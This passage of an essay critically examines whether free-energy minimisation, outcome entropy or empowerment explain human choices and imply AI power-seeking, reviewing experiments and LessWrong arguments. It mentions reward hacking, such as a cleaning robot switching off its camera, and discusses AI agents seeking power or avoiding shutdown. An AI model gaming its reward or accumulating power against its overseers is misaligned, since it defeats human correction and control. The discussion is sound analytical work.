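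The third premise is the weakest. Kiefer describes a strong version of it, in which variational and thermodynamic free energy differ only in their units, as in the three-state device that inferred which coin someone had drawn. Nobody has shown that brains work like that device. If neurons turned out to represent probabilities by their firing rates, much as a computer stores a number, the argument would imply that people have no real desires either, and most readers would then reject the premise.

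To see how much the source of the variation matters, suppose two robots run the same program for maximising occupancy. The first picks its actions with a formula that generates random-looking numbers, and the second uses thermal noise from a resistor. The first robot chooses each action as often as the second does, and an observer couldn't tell them apart. Heat does drive the second robot's choices, but it's hard to believe that replacing the formula with a resistor gave the robot desires. Kiefer accepts that hardware noise would be only a first step and says that in living things such variability pervades the whole system. He would need to explain why more noise, in more places, produces desires as well as unpredictability.

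Kiefer also thinks that the lack of real motivation explains reward hacking, in which an AI system maximises its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its camera so that it no longer sees any mess. He acknowledges that people do something similar when they take drugs, but argues that a person can have reasons to stop, while an agent that only maximises a reward can't. That contrast concerns the agent's goal, not the material it runs on. The occupancy agents in the simulations ran on ordinary digital computers and had no separate reward to tamper with.

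He would reply that a program can revise its goals only according to fixed rules, whereas living things can change even deep drives, such as fear. People can do this, but brains also change according to fixed physical laws. If unchanging rules at the lowest level ruled out real motivation, they would rule it out for hares and people as well as for computers.

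## Do people keep their options open, and does outcome entropy explain it?

People will give up money to keep options open and to make their own choices. Many also prefer a lottery over several snacks to a single snack of similar value, as they would if they valued outcome entropy. But people in a lottery don't control which snack they get, and in experiments that separate control from chance, outcome entropy explains little of what people do.

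### A lottery for hungry students

Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, cite one experiment as the empirical test of the hypothesis that people prefer to keep their options open. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) reported it in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*. They tested 20 students at the University of Salzburg, 16 of them women, and asked them not to eat for at least three and a half hours beforehand. Each student rated 18 snacks, and the experimenters used only the six in the middle of that student's ranking, so that nobody would be playing for a snack they loved or hated.

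In each of 300 trials, the student chose between two sets, each with one to four different snacks. She knew that at the end the experimenters would pick one trial at random and give her one snack from the set she had chosen, each with equal probability. The outcome entropy of a set of $n$ snacks is therefore $\ln n$, which is zero for one snack and 1.386 nats for four. In half the trials, the two sets had similar expected utility but different numbers of snacks.

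The first analysis used a regression to predict each student's choices from the differences between the two sets in expected utility, risk (the variance of the utilities) and outcome entropy. The coefficient for entropy was positive for 16 of the 20 students and significant on average across the group. Individually, 14 students significantly favoured entropy and three significantly avoided it. Adding entropy to the model improved the fit for 16 students, even after a penalty for the extra parameter, but this second group of 16 includes the three who avoided entropy.

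For the second analysis, Schwartenbeck and colleagues compared two models of the students' choices. One scored each set by the KL divergence between its predicted outcomes and the student's preferences, and the other used the same formula without the entropy term. They estimated each student's preferences from her choices, along with a "precision" that controls how reliably she picks the set with the better score. The KL model fitted better for 15 of the 20 students. The other five were the four with negative entropy coefficients and one with a coefficient near zero. One student accounted for about two-thirds of the KL model's total advantage, although their comparison method limits the influence of outliers.

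With the same precision for every student, the two models fitted about equally well overall. In the KL model, precision multiplies the entropy as well as the preferences, so it also determines how strongly a student is drawn to larger sets. The KL model's advantage therefore depended on letting the strength of this attraction vary between students.

The researchers also looked at trials in which the KL model predicted a clear preference for one set and the utility model didn't. In 75 per cent of these trials, the students chose the set the KL model predicted. This is not a fully independent test, because both models had already been fitted to the same students' choices.

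In a control experiment, 19 students chose between sets of one to four colours and then saw a square in one of the colours from their set. They again tended to prefer the larger set, although no colour earned them anything.

### Did surprise minimisation win?

Schwartenbeck and colleagues conclude that minimising surprise explains the choices better than maximising utility alone. But their utility model defines utility as the log of a preference probability, so it already minimises average surprisal. The model that fits the choices better minimises the KL divergence, which can rank the same choices differently, as in the earlier example of the three outcomes.

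Suppose a student likes all six snacks equally. A single snack and a set of four both have an average surprisal of $\ln 6$, or 1.792 nats, so an agent that minimised average surprisal would have no preference between them. The KL divergence is 1.792 nats for the single snack and 0.405 for the set of four. With a precision of 1, the KL model predicts that she will choose the set of four 80 per cent of the time.

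An economist could make the same prediction by adding an outcome-entropy bonus to expected utility. If utility is the log of the preference probability and the bonus has a weight of 1, the two models have the same equation, so no set of choices could be used to distinguish them. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* accordingly describes surprise minimisation as an extension of utility maximisation rather than its opposite.

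Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model could include such a bonus. They argue that active inference requires the entropy term, whereas an economist would add it only to fit the data. That would be an advantage if the theory fixed the term's sign and size. A KL model does fix the sign, but three students showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. It doesn't fix the size in practice, because the researchers estimated precision from the choices they were trying to explain. Other models make surprise unattractive. *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Sumiya and Katahira, 2020) proposes that a surprising outcome loses some of its value, so people become more averse to risk when outcomes often surprise them.

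### What else could make four snacks attractive?

The snack experiment doesn't test whether students want control, because chance decides which snack a student gets once she has chosen a set of four. The 1.386 nats measure the uncertainty that remains after her choice, and empowerment subtracts that uncertainty. A test of whether she wants to keep her options open would let her choose a set first and pick a snack from it later.

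Curiosity is also an unlikely explanation for the snack results, because the students knew the odds and learned the outcome of only one trial, at the end. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, distinguish between an option that is known to pay off half the time and one whose odds are unknown. An agent can learn about the odds of the second by trying it, whereas the uncertainty of the first may put off an agent that dislikes risk. By that standard, the snack lotteries offered nothing to learn, although the 2015 paper describes the students' preference as evidence for "epistemic value". The colour experiment is harder to interpret, because a student who sees one square after another may be curious about the next one or bored with the last.

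The regression separates entropy from one kind of risk attitude, a liking or dislike for variance in utility. It can't separate entropy from the number of snacks, because every snack in a set was equally likely. A student who hopes for her favourite will tend to like large sets, since four snacks picked at random from the six include it two-thirds of the time, compared with one-sixth for a single snack. She might also add up the values of the snacks as if she would get them all, or simply prefer a fuller screen.

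### Doors that disappear

A computer game in *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) makes the cost of keeping an option easier to see. Three doors each led to a room. Each click inside a room usually paid the player a few cents, drawn at random, while a click on another door moved the player there but paid nothing. In one version all the doors stayed open, and in the other a door shrank with every click made elsewhere and vanished for good after 15 such clicks.

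In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each, and the average payment was 3 cents in every room. Players whose doors could vanish switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for the others. They lost 14 per cent of the money they could have earned by staying in one room, while the others lost 8 per cent. Some switching was reasonable, because players had to find out what the rooms paid. But in a second experiment, with 105 people, neither practice nor a description of the payments removed the effect of vanishing doors, even though the description stated that all three rooms paid the same on average. In a third, with 86 people, the effect persisted when each switch also cost 3 cents.

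The fourth experiment is the most relevant to empowerment. Shin and Ariely let some players bring back a vanished door with one click, either free or for a fee of 6 or 30 cents. Players with free reactivation could reach any room as easily as players with permanent doors, so they had the same empowerment over the rooms and the same payments to choose from.

| Condition | Average number of switches |
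|---|---|
| Doors never vanish | 6.1 |
| Doors vanish for good | 12.8 |
| Doors vanish, free to bring back | 10.4 |
| Doors vanish, 6 cents to bring back | 13.0 |
| Doors vanish, 30 cents to bring back | 12.1 |

Shin and Ariely conclude that people dislike seeing an option disappear, and that this dislike matters more than a desire for flexibility. The difference between the first and third rows supports this conclusion, since neither outcome entropy nor empowerment can account for it. However, the experiment had only 91 participants in five groups, and it couldn't rule out that flexibility explains some of the smaller difference between free reactivation and permanent loss.

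### Choosing to choose

Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, asked whether people value a choice that brings them no extra money. In each trial, participants first chose between a "free" option, which let them select either of two abstract images, and a "forced" option, which required them to select the image the computer marked. The selected image then paid a reward with a probability they had learned in training.

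In the first experiment, with 58 people, the forced image gave a reward as often as the better of the two free images. Participants chose the free option 64 per cent of the time. They did so even when the forced image and one free image always gave a reward and the other free image never did, so having a choice could only lead to a mistake. Most of them then selected the rewarding image every time. Their actions and rewards had almost no entropy, but they still had an alternative.

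A second experiment, with 36 people, measured how strong this preference was. The better free image gave a reward 75 per cent of the time, and the forced image had to give one about 88 per cent of the time before participants, on average, had no preference between the two options.

The third experiment, with the same 36 people, ruled out outcome entropy as an explanation. All the images now gave a reward 75 per cent of the time, and under the forced option the computer picked one of two images at random. The forced option therefore produced images with an entropy of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two images, and the rewards were equally uncertain under both options. Participants still chose the free option 69 per cent of the time, which an agent that cared only about outcome entropy would have had no reason to do.

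Empowerment explains this preference better, but doesn't explain its size. In an experiment by Munuera and colleagues, the computer sometimes replaced the image a participant had selected with the other one. The formula for channel capacity can be used to calculate how much control participants still had over the images.

| Chance of a swap | Empowerment over the images (nats) | Choices of the free option |
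|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 69% |
| 15% | 0.270 | about 67% |
| 30% | 0.082 | about 64% |

Participants lost almost nine-tenths of their empowerment over the images, but their preference for free choice didn't fall by a statistically significant amount. Swaps did make them less likely to return to the free option after a forced trial. Munuera and colleagues think participants were trying to keep control when something threatened it. Their results also fit the simpler account that people like making a selection even when it has little effect. How much control people feel they have may matter too. In *Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics*, participants who felt a larger difference in control between two tasks were more willing to give up money to play the one with more control, though the correlation was weak (0.26).

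### Exploring without a score

These experiments offered only two or three options at a time. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Franziska Brändle and colleagues studied choices among many more options, using data from 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements to make as many as 720 objects. They tended to make objects that allowed many further combinations, as an agent seeking empowerment would. The tendency disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable objects, which suggests that players relied on everyday knowledge to guess what an object could be used for.

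This is the largest study of its kind, and it concerns what players can do next rather than chance outcomes. But the game's goal is to discover objects, and an object with many uses helps players do that, so they may have valued empowerment only as a means to discovery.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, had 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. Players could gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters, but they had no stated goal and saw no score. For each player, the researchers separately calculated the entropy of the situations she visited, the information she gained, and her empowerment summed over those situations.

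Adults who scored higher on any of the three measures also tended to discover more in the game. For children, this held for entropy and empowerment but not for information gain. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a search for variety may guide early exploration and a search for control may matter more later.

The correlations don't show whether the players wanted empowerment. Someone who tries many things will reach more situations, make more discoveries and learn what more of the actions do. The researchers counted untried actions as giving the player little control, so active players could gain empowerment on this measure without seeking it.

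The researchers also trained artificial agents with a reward for entropy. These agents had less entropy than the other trained agents, perhaps because the reward was for variation in the raw details of the game, while the researchers' measure counted only differences that a player could easily control.

### Which entropy did each experiment measure?

| Experiment | What the experimenters varied or measured | Quantity it concerns |
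|---|---|---|
| Snack and colour lotteries | Number of equally likely outcomes | Outcome entropy that remains after a choice |
| Disappearing doors | Whether unused doors vanish | Access to rooms, which free reactivation preserves |
| Free and forced choice | Who selects the image, and how often the computer swaps it | Empowerment, separately from outcome entropy |
| Little Alchemy 2 | How many further combinations an object allows | The number of things a player can do next, which is close to empowerment |
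| Crafter | Situations visited and the effects of actions | Entropy of visited situations, and empowerment |

None of these researchers measured thermodynamic entropy, which would have required measuring heat. A student's preference for four snacks over one doesn't show whether her brain uses less energy or moves closer to thermal equilibrium.

The choices also cannot confirm or refute the free-energy principle, which, as Ramstead grants, no experiment can falsify. They can count against a particular model built using the principle, but only if the modeller has fully specified it. Either result would fit some version of the theory. An active-inference model predicts a preference for large sets if it treats the drawn snack as a hidden state that the student will discover, like the hare's two patches of food, but not if it treats the draw as noise, like the meals in the mixed meadow.

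A stricter test would keep the number of snacks the same and vary their probabilities. Four snacks with probabilities of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent have an outcome entropy of 0.17 nats, compared with 1.386 when they are equally likely. If students like all four about equally, a KL model with a precision estimated from earlier choices predicts how often they should prefer the lottery with equal probabilities. A student who only likes seeing more snacks on the screen should have no preference between the two lotteries.

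## Is minimising free energy a form of power-seeking?

Some AI safety researchers fear that artificial agents would keep their options open on a much larger scale than Shin and Ariely's players did with three doors, holding on to as much control as they could get because control helps with almost any goal. This is called power-seeking, and a few writers have argued that it is the same thing as minimising free energy. The two overlap, since an agent can often make the world less surprising by controlling more of it. But an agent can also do this by destroying its own alternatives, which reduces its power.

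### Alice, Bob and the chessboard

Jonas Hallgren (2023), in *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a game of chess between Alice and Bob. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Options are valuable only under uncertainty. A player who sees a forced checkmate in eight moves needs only those moves.
2. Some of the variables that determine the future of the board belong to Alice, because she can predict them almost perfectly. The rest belong to Bob or the surroundings.
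3. The better Alice can predict the game, the more power she has over it. If she could read Bob's mind, she would have as much power as the game allows.
4. Alice's predictive power rises as that of Bob and the surroundings falls.
5. So gaining power is the same as minimising "environmental variational free energy".

In support of the first premise, Hallgren mentions chess programs that score positions at random. They still play better when they search more deeply, apparently because they reach positions with more available moves. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of four scores is 1.03 points above the mean, and the best of sixteen is 1.77 points above. But the player benefits from the extra moves only if she sees their scores before choosing; otherwise, sixteen moves are worth no more than four. Options of this kind are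 valuable to an agent that expects to learn something before it uses them.

The premise is too strong as a claim about all power-seeking, because someone who knows exactly what she wants and how to get it may still need money.

The third premise is mistaken because being able to predict something doesn't mean being able to control it. An astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot change it. A player who knows what her opponent is thinking may learn only that she will lose in two moves whatever she does.

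Hallgren summarises the fourth premise in an equation: the agent's part and the environment's part add up to 1, so if one falls the other must rise. We can make this exact with the entropies that distinguished the four doors from the random machine:

$$H(O)=I(A;O)+H(O\mid A)$$

Here $A$ stands for Alice's moves and $O$ for the resulting positions. Dividing by $H(O)$ turns the two terms on the right into shares that add up to 1. Suppose Alice and Bob each pick among their own moves with equal probability, and every pair of moves leads to a different position. All values are in nats.

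| Moves available | All uncertainty, $H(O)$ | Alice's part, $I(A;O)$ | Bob's part, $H(O\mid A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four each | 2.773 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Four for Alice, one for Bob | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 |
| One each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Bob loses his choices, Alice's share rises from half to all, but the amount she controls stays at 1.386 nats. In the last row, Bob's part is still zero and Alice has no power. An agent that cared only about the last column would be indifferent between the second and third rows.

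That column also gives the best reading of "environmental variational free energy". Hallgren counts the ways the game could continue, and the logarithm of that count is an entropy. He doesn't specify a generative model or a belief, and calculating a variational free energy requires both.

### Which free energy?

Hallgren introduces free energy using the example of room temperature. Molecules in a cold room have fewer possible states than in a warm one, so someone rewarded for predicting their states would prefer the cold room. He infers that lower free energy, lower temperature and lower entropy go together.

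The opposite is true of Helmholtz free energy. Cooling a body by one degree at constant volume lowers its thermodynamic entropy but raises its Helmholtz free energy. The rise is roughly the body's thermodynamic entropy times one degree, which is about 131 joules for a mole of hydrogen near room temperature. Hallgren's chain of reasoning works if "free energy" means the average surprisal of someone predicting the molecules.

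The discussion under the post contains both meanings. One commenter describes life as a structure that dissipates free energy, and objects that agents need free energy to think and act. On this view, an agent's power can't outgrow the supply for long, and an agent that uses up the stores in its environment may cause a collapse. The commenter means physical free energy, as in food or fuel, and an agent that minimises its surprise may want as much of it as possible. Hallgren calls the point very relevant but doesn't separate the two quantities. The discussion comes closest to the distinction in another of his replies, where he says he wants to describe power-seeking by information entropy.

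He is also unsure whether he needs free-energy minimisation at all, and he grants that his measure doesn't identify which kinds of power-seeking are dangerous.

### Does losing power mean maximum entropy?

Another commenter asked whether escaping death amounts to minimising free energy. Hallgren replied that, if the goal is the survival of one's offspring, a dead agent has no power over the future, which is the same as "max entropy or chaos over the future". This seems to contradict the maximum occupancy principle, under which a dead agent has zero entropy and a living one has high entropy. It also seems to contradict Schwartenbeck and colleagues, who link having options to high outcome entropy.

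Suppose a farmer can plant any of four crops and cares about what grows in her field. If she is equally likely to plant each one, the crop has an entropy of 1.386 nats, and knowing her choice reduces it to zero. If she dies and her heirs choose at random, the entropy is still 1.386 nats, but knowing what she did this year doesn't reduce it.

| | Range of crops, $H(O)$ | Uncertainty given her actions, $H(O\mid A)$ | Her control, $I(A;O)$ |
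|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Dead, heirs choose at random | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 |
| Dead, heirs always plant barley | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second column shows what Hallgren calls "chaos", which is high when the agent has no power. Accounts that connect options with entropy refer to the range of outcomes or actions open to her. Control is the first column minus the second, so on both accounts she loses control when she dies.

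The last row shows that losing power doesn't require high entropy. If her heirs always plant barley, the future is perfectly predictable, but she still has no influence over it. A more accurate version of Hallgren's remark is that the uncertainty left once her actions are known is as large as it can be, since $H(O\mid A)$ can't exceed $H(O)$. His remark also doesn't support Kiefer's argument that death should attract an entropy maximiser, because that argument concerned the matter in a dying body.

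Elsewhere in his replies, Hallgren contradicts this agreement by saying that removing external chaos from the future is "the same thing as minimising the number of potential timelines". Removing chaos lowers $H(O\mid A)$, but reducing the number of possible futures lowers $H(O)$, and an agent with only one possible future has no options.

### Welding the dial

Roman Leventov, whom Hallgren thanks for discussions, makes a broader claim by equating minimising expected free energy with instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same means, such as money or staying switched on. He argues that an active-inference agent should minimise expected free energy over its whole life, which for an AI system may have no fixed end. In his view, the agent can always do better by planning further ahead and carrying out its plans more reliably.

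However, expected free energy includes the agent's preferences. An agent that prefers warmth and one that prefers cold both minimise expected free energy, but they will try to set a shared thermostat to different temperatures. Expected free energy has two parts, average surprisal and expected information gain, and only expected information gain is the same for agents with the same model and different preferences. The formula alone therefore makes all such agents seek information, but it doesn't make them all seek money or control.

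*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the more specific claim that instrumental goals converge on empowerment no matter how much final goals vary. An agent with narrow preferences can be a counterexample.

Suppose a gardener has a greenhouse with a dial that sets one of four temperatures. Her preferences give 20 °C a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. One night in ten, a cat knocks the dial from wherever she set it to one of the other settings at random. She can leave the dial free, or weld it at 20 °C for good. She has a reliable thermometer, so there is no ambiguity, and the expected free energy for one night is just the KL divergence from her preferences. If she welds the dial, this is $-\ln 0.97$, or 0.030 nats. If she leaves it free and sets it to 20 °C, it is

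$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.97}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1/3}{0.01}=0.053$$

| | Dial free | Dial welded |
|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy at 20 °C | 0.053 | 0.030 |
| Uncertainty after she chooses a setting | 0.435 | 0 |
| Empowerment over the temperature | 0.951 | 0 |

So she welds it. By Hallgren's measure she has gained power, because the cat no longer affects the temperature. By the empowerment measure she has lost all her power. Both descriptions fit the ordinary use of the word "power" to some extent, since she has secured what she wants but can no longer get anything else.

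With broader preferences she would leave the dial free. If she liked all four temperatures equally, welding the dial would score 1.386 nats, while turning it at random each evening would score zero. She would also have a reason to keep the dial free if she expected to learn that her plants needed a different temperature. Even with narrow preferences, she would leave it free if the cat came on fewer than about 8 per cent of nights, because such rare visits roughly match the small probabilities she gives to the other temperatures, not because she values being able to turn the dial. A gardener who minimised average surprisal would weld the dial if the cat ever came.

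### Universal AI and empowerment

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, offer a more formal argument about AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and plans its actions to maximise reward. No real computer could run it. A later design, Self-AIXI, avoids AIXI's exhaustive planning by predicting its own actions from a weighted mixture of policies, $\zeta$, which it updates as it learns.

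Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the KL divergence of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ from this mixture. They then relate the penalty to variational empowerment, an estimate of empowerment that uses a learned approximation. Leaving out the averaging over histories, their key equation is

$$\mathcal{E}=-\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i^*\,\|\,\zeta_i\big)+I(z;h)$$

where $z$ is a sequence of actions and $h$ is the history that results. As the agent learns, the mixture approaches the optimal policy and the divergence falls to zero. They take this to mean that variational empowerment is at its maximum, and conclude that an ideal reward-maximiser also maximises empowerment. On this view, an AI system could seek power out of curiosity as well as for the sake of a reward, and their example is an AI scientist that wants only to find the truth.

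But a divergence of zero only makes the estimate equal to the mutual information. The mutual information needn't rise, because it depends on what the agent's actions can do in its present situation. Suppose the gardener is such an agent and gets a reward for every night at 20 °C. At first, her mixture gives equal probability to welding and not welding, so the optimal policy, welding, diverges from it by 0.693 nats. Once she has learned to weld, the divergence is zero. By the formula, this is a gain of 0.693 nats, but when she welds, her empowerment over the temperature falls from 0.951 to zero.

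Their own convergence result supports this objection. They argue that their agent does as well as AIXI at maximising reward in the limit. Such an agent should give up control whenever that brings more reward.

The equation also depends on a doubtful substitution. Empowerment requires the probability of an action given its result, but Hayashi and Takahashi replace this with the probability with which the agent chooses the action. Suppose the guest in the house with four doors picks one by tossing coins. Anyone who finds her in the red room knows she took the red door, so the probability of that action given its result is 1, although she chose it with probability 1/4. If we put 1/4 in place of 1, the mutual information for her choice is zero instead of 1.386 nats.

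The connection to free energy is even weaker. They split free energy into prediction error and a second term, then reverse the sign of the second term to get variational empowerment. An agent can therefore lower the total by predicting better, even if its empowerment falls. Their work includes no experiments, but they imagine an agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward, and say that an empowerment-seeking agent will prefer the one that offers more control. This is true only because they assume the agent seeks empowerment.

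### Is the principle too general?

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, objects that the principle is true by definition and applies equally to bacteria and human brains, so it can't help to explain either. He proposes testing any claim that the principle implies some behaviour by checking whether a very simple model of something that keeps itself intact and stable behaves that way. If it doesn't, the claim is false. The claim that the principle implies power-seeking fails this test, because a thermostat in a sturdy case can keep a room at a steady temperature for years without acquiring more resources.

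Byrnes also asks what would happen if two thermostats controlled the same heater, for example one that switches on below 18 °C and one that switches on below 21 °C. If the heater needs a signal from both, the room stays near 18 °C, and if either signal is enough, it stays near 21 °C. An engineer can work this out in seconds by thinking about feedback, and Byrnes doubts that treating the thermostats as predicting a constant temperature would make it easier. He later added that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want, which he thinks active inference can't accommodate. Hallgren's argument has a similar weakness, because being able to predict every day of her sentence doesn't give a prisoner more power.

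In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov (2023) answers that the principle is valuable mainly because it is general. Nobody knows how future AI systems will work, so he wants a vocabulary for goals and agency that applies to any design. He adds that a lizard's brain isn't obviously a reward-maximiser either, and that scientists should test which description predicts its behaviour better.

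Leventov cites a 2022 experiment, in which neurons in a dish appeared to learn the video game Pong, as an example of something that would be hard to explain otherwise. A commenter noted that the neurons seemed to hit the ball only about once per rally, with little improvement. Leventov admitted that he had only skimmed the paper and said the example wasn't central to his case.

More importantly for power-seeking, Leventov grants that active inference is "merely inspired by" the free-energy principle, because the principle doesn't explain where an agent's preferences about the future come from. If so, we can't use the principle to predict whether an agent will seek power, since that depends on the agent's preferences, as the gardener's choice did. He also says that active inference includes expected-utility maximisation as a special case. It therefore applies to more kinds of agent, but we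 can conclude less about what they all do.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, notes that some power-seeking theorems prove only that agents tend to keep options open or avoid shutdown. To support fears of catastrophe, they would have to show that agents pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He compares power to money, which would help him with many of his goals, though he wouldn't rob a bank to get it.

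Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's result that, if we assume little about an agent's design, we can expect it to favour only a few means: preserving its options, preserving its goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. These can conflict. Welding the dial, for example, leaves less to chance but destroys the gardener's options.

Thorstad's criticism also applies to Hayashi and Takahashi, whom he doesn't discuss. They argue from empowerment to power that may conflict with human interests, but empowerment doesn't depend on whether anyone else has lost control. The gardener's free dial gives her 0.951 nats of empowerment whether it belongs to her or she has taken it from a neighbour.
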